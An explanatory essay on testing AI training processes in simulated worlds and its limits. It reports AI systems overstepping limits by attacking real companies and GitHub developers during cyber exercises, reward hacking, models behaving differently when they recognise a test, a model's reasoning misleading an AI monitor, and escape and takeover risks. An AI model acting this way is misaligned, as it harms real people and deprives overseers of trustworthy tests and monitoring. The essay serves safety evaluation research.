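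A bad training process can pass the test if the criterion is too simple. *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2020) describes hypothetical self-driving cars that are rewarded for avoiding accidents, driving smoothly and keeping close to the legal speed. The cars could get the maximum reward by locking their doors and cruising the highway without passengers.

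Anyone watching would recognise this failure, but another of their examples is less obvious. A chatbot meant to make people happy might do so by making them less intelligent, and a generation could pass before anyone noticed. A program can count this as a failure only if the simulator tracks intelligence and models how conversations affect it.

Testers could use an AI as a judge instead of a short program, but the AI under test might mislead it. Anthropic ran one of its AI monitors on the record of the PyPI incident. When the record included Mythos 5's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 1 percent of the actions, because Mythos 5's repeated statements that everything was simulated persuaded the monitor. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50 percent. The judge in a simulated world should therefore base at least part of its decision on what happened there, independent of the AI's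 explanation.

### Worlds written by an AI

Very few companies could write hundreds of such worlds by hand, but an AI could generate them. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose a similar method for their own kind of test, in which an AI given a description of the intended behaviour could suggest requirements, construct examples that exercise them, and set the loss functions and thresholds. It could also study how candidate models fail and look for missing requirements.

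A large collection of generated worlds may consist mostly of near-duplicates, and the generator's probabilities determine how much each kind of requirement counts. If a coup is possible in only one of every 10,000 worlds an AI writes, a test of 300 worlds will most likely include no such world, so its bound provides almost no evidence about coups. The generator and learner seem most likely to share blind spots when both come from the same company's models.

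A generator that adapts to the model's behaviour should be better at finding faults, but the theorems don't cover it because it no longer draws from a fixed distribution. Anthropic used an adaptive generator for its replications. An AI auditor simulated the environment and tried to draw out bad behaviour, so the 82 percent figure is probably higher than a fixed environment would give.

Anthropic also measured biased reasoning in 12 scenarios, running each five times. Repeating a scenario doesn't add a new one, just as simulating the same towns for longer doesn't add towns. Anthropic designed the scenarios to provoke biased reasoning, so they are useful for comparing models but not for estimating how often it occurs. Even if the 12 had been drawn at random and a model passed every run, the results would rule out only failure in more than about 22 percent of scenarios.

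Testers can get the benefits of both methods by using them at different times. During development, engineers can use an adaptive generator to look for faults and add whatever they find to the environment distribution. For the final test, they stop changing the generator and draw new worlds from it.

### Recognising a test

Unlike a robot arm, a language model might behave differently because someone is grading it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

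Training that makes a model look safer can also make it more aware of tests. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a collaboration with OpenAI, covers 26 tests of covert actions, meaning rule-breaking that a model hides. Training against one type of covert action reduced the overall rate in OpenAI's o3 model from 13 percent to 0.4 percent, but the share of cases in which o3 mentioned being tested rose from 2.3 to 4.5 percent. The researchers think greater awareness probably caused part of the improvement. o3 mentioned being tested too rarely for this to explain most of the improvement, but models don't always write down what they notice.

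In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examine whether models can distinguish tests from real use and whether they tend to do so. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In their scenarios, the model acts as a research assistant inside a simulated AI company and has opportunities to sabotage safety research.

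*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves in Theorem 1 that if two AIs act identically in every situation a test can produce but differently elsewhere, no result of that test can tell them apart. This follows almost immediately from the assumption, but it means that more tests of the same kind don't help distinguish them.

In Santos-Grueiro's example, an agent must get past lava to reach a goal on a small grid. Blue guardrails mark the safe route in all 1,000 test layouts, but in only half of the layouts in real use. One agent always avoids lava. Another relies on the guardrails and gets lost without them. A third treats them as a sign of a test and takes a dangerous shortcut when they are missing. All three look safe in the tests. If the 1,000 layouts were random draws from real use, passing all of them would rule out failure rates above 0.3 percent. But every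 test layout has guardrails, and two of the agents are unreliable in the half of real layouts that don't.

To show that a language model can behave this way, Santos-Grueiro used only ordinary training methods to make a small one, Llama-3.2-3B, comply when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation and behave differently when the prompt only implied it. Because this training was deliberate, the result is not evidence of how often the behaviour arises by accident.

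Corollary 1 limits how much behaviour in tests can differ from behaviour in use:

difference in behaviour ≤ √(2 × information)

The difference is the total variation distance between the AI's actions in the two settings. The information measures how much the AI's observations reveal about which setting it is in. Suppose half of the cases are tests, and the AI guesses correctly 55 percent of the time, with every guess equally reliable. The information is then about 0.005 (in natural-log units), so a failure rate can differ by at most 10 percentage points between tests and use. At 60 percent accuracy the limit is 20 points, and at about 95 percent it reaches roughly 100 points and no longer restricts the failure rate. To limit the difference to 1 point, the AI must guess correctly no more than about 50.5 percent of the time.

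This is very hard to achieve, because an AI that behaves well only when it suspects a test may treat any oddity as a clue. Details that never affected a delivery robot, such as the bakery's opening hours, then matter. An AI that counted the 1,000 details in the earlier example could recognise a simulated town more than 99 percent of the time.

### Mistaking reality for a test

In the 2026 incidents, some models made the opposite mistake and treated the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic's assessment covers four incidents, all in exercises where the instructions stated that there was no internet access. The company at first accepted the models' written explanations that they thought their targets were part of the simulation, but later concluded that the models had favoured this view in their reasoning despite considerable evidence against it.

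The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgement for only 1 percent. It could evidently recognise a real system but rarely did so in the middle of the task.

Recognising that the internet might be real made little difference to the model's actions. Anthropic replayed the record from just before the model committed to its plan and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model mentioned this possibility rose from 11 to 88 percent, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45 percent of them. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the software by the original route. Even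 then, the model looked for a simulated way to upload the software in 22 percent of replays.

Claude Opus 4.7 failed for a different reason. It came across a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, wrote that the company's site was real, and attacked it anyway. When Anthropic questioned it at various points in the record, 75 percent of its answers were that it had permission. Adding a notice that access was forbidden reduced the share of replays in which it interacted with the site from about 69 to 23 percent. Even a simulation that an AI takes for reality must therefore include cases where the AI's permission is unclear.

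Mythos 5 also acted against real people in tests by AISI, which had deliberately left internet access on. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In one run, an agent tried to get malicious code into a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the model's reasoning that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but adds that the model apparently considered the developers there part of the test.

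Newer models behave better in such tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in 31 and 33 percent of runs, respectively, always after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation. The results therefore can't settle what the models would do on real systems.

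In about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's reinforcement-learning episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest actions by noting that its surroundings were fake. Anthropic could not identify a single cause of this biased reasoning, but it suggests that models may assume they are in a simulation because much of their training takes place in simulations. If training in simulations teaches this habit, the process may produce an AI that carries it into real use.

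### AIs that know only a simulated world

The models in these incidents had learned about the real internet before anyone gave them an exercise. Under Kalai's proposal, each AI instead learns everything it knows inside its simulated world, so it has nothing to compare that world with. Jacob Cannell's 2022 proposal for "simboxes", simulated worlds sealed off from ours, relies on the same idea.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a similar safeguard for AIs that learn by trial and error. The AI learns in a simulator instead of the real world, and a human then judges whether its behaviour there is acceptable. They prove that this check takes a reasonable amount of computing if the human can recognise a bad outcome. They also warn that "the simulator *is* the ceiling" for what such an AI can learn, and that simulating human interactions is much harder than simulating a game.

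One advantage of testing the whole training process rather than a finished model is that the simulated world can include the developer's own tests. The AI learns in that world, takes its safety tests there, and then enters what looks like real use, where the failure criterion still applies. An AI that behaves well only during safety tests would misbehave in the simulated years that follow, and the testers would see it. They would also catch an AI that had learned to treat every computer as fake. A finished model that already knows our world would be much harder to fool.

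These tests depend on convincing synthetic data. The easiest way to produce a library for an invented world is to have an existing language model write it, but that model learned from our world and may include details from it. Its style can also reveal that the world is simulated. Anthropic suspects that its newer models sometimes recognised an exercise because messages supposedly from humans read as if an AI had written them.

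Real training data also contain descriptions of companies testing AIs in simulations, such as Kalai's talk, which a sealed world leaves out. If reading such material leads an AI to look for signs of a test, only the real AI will do so, and the 300 simulated runs will miss the problem, just as they missed the ban on night sirens. Testers could add similar material to the simulated libraries, but the simulated AIs would then have the same reason to wonder whether their world was real, and could correctly conclude that it wasn't.

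### An AI that changes its world

Once people use an AI, it starts to change the world they tested it for. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues distinguish an AI that changes the world during learning because this increases its reward from one that changes it only after release. The self-driving cars that get rid of their passengers are an example of the first kind. A video service's recommendation system is an example of the second, since it only learned what viewers liked, and binge viewing emerged after its launch. They prove that learning from a fixed body of data doesn't produce the first kind. They don't count the second as an AI alignment problem, because any technology can have unforeseen effects, but a failure criterion could still include both kinds.

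Kalai's tests can capture some of this feedback, because the AI acts in each world and the world responds, for as long as the testers choose. This is an improvement over a fixed list of questions. But the simulator has to predict responses for which there may be no data, such as how people change their work, politics or friendships when a capable AI becomes available to everyone.

Copies of an AI can also affect one another. In four runs of the same exercise, Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company. The model found accounts in the company's system, such as "ctf@example.com", that Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left. A set of 300 separate worlds with one AI in each would never include this kind of interaction.

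A company that sees 300 clean test runs will trust its training process more and may give the real AI control over systems that the simulated AIs never controlled. The test remains relevant only if the simulated companies respond to good results in the same way. The next model will also learn from text and records that the first one helped to produce, so an environment distribution that was reasonable before the first release may not be reasonable for the second.

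### No room for mistakes

In an essay on controlling the motivations of advanced AI, Joe Carlsmith calls the central problem "generalization without room for mistakes". An AI with a real opportunity to take control must turn it down, but nobody can check whether it will without taking the risk. So developers have to test the AI on safe inputs and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to dangerous ones. Safe inputs also become scarcer as AIs improve, because an AI that is better at hacking or manipulation has dangerous options in more situations.

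Simulation can provide safe inputs that resemble dangerous ones, since an AI can overthrow a simulated government without hurting anyone. But the AI still runs on a real computer and might escape. If 300 training runs produce 300 AIs, each with a 0.1 percent chance of escaping, there is a 26 percent chance that at least one will. The isolation in Anthropic's exercises failed because of a configuration mistake. An AI that knows only a simulated world might find it harder to exploit such a mistake, but one capable enough to be worth testing might also learn quickly.

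Carlsmith doesn't think this makes the task impossible. He is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, even if that chance has never come up, and he notes that engineers landed people on the moon without a practice landing. An AI only has to behave well on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet, and success on the first of these is evidence about later ones. Researchers can also study an AI far more thoroughly than a person, by testing it on a huge variety of inputs and isolating the causes of any bad behaviour.

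These are good reasons not to demand certainty, but the comparison with a friend is limited, because much of our confidence in friends comes from experience with other people, including many who had the chance to do harm. We have no such experience with a new kind of AI, and simulated worlds can replace it only to the extent that the AI would behave the same way in reality.

### Tests drawn from real use

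To test for ordinary failures, developers can use records of how people already use their models instead of inventing environments. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* argues that traditional test suites may be too narrow to cover all the uses in which a new model could misbehave. Tests drawn from real use include requests that test designers would not have thought of.

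Simulated deployments also seem harder to tell from real use than traditional tests are. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* found that models showed awareness of being evaluated at generally similar rates in simulated deployment and in actual use, while the rates varied widely across individual traditional tests. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that models can't tell the two settings apart, because a model could voice suspicion equally often in both and still detect clues that it never mentions.

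Records of real use help most with failures that are common enough to count. The researchers tracked the weekly number of misbehaviour incidents per 100,000 responses. Ruling out a failure rate of one per 100,000 takes about 300,000 responses without a failure, which is feasible for a large company. Ruling out a rate of one in a billion would take about 3 billion. The paper therefore describes traditional tests as still crucial for stress-testing and for rare, severe risks.

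A record of past use also shows only how people used an earlier model. People may make different requests of a more capable model, and during a long task the new model's first unusual action can make the rest of the record irrelevant. The method therefore suits short exchanges better than agents that work for hours, like those in the 2026 incidents.

Kalai's testers could use real records to build whole environments. For example, they could divide the data by country, language or year, run the training process on each part, and let the resulting AI act in a simulation of that place or time. Such environments would reflect how people behave rather than engineers' guesses. But they would all come from one world's history, in which no AI has yet taken over a country. The records would therefore contain no examples of the failures that are most important to prevent.
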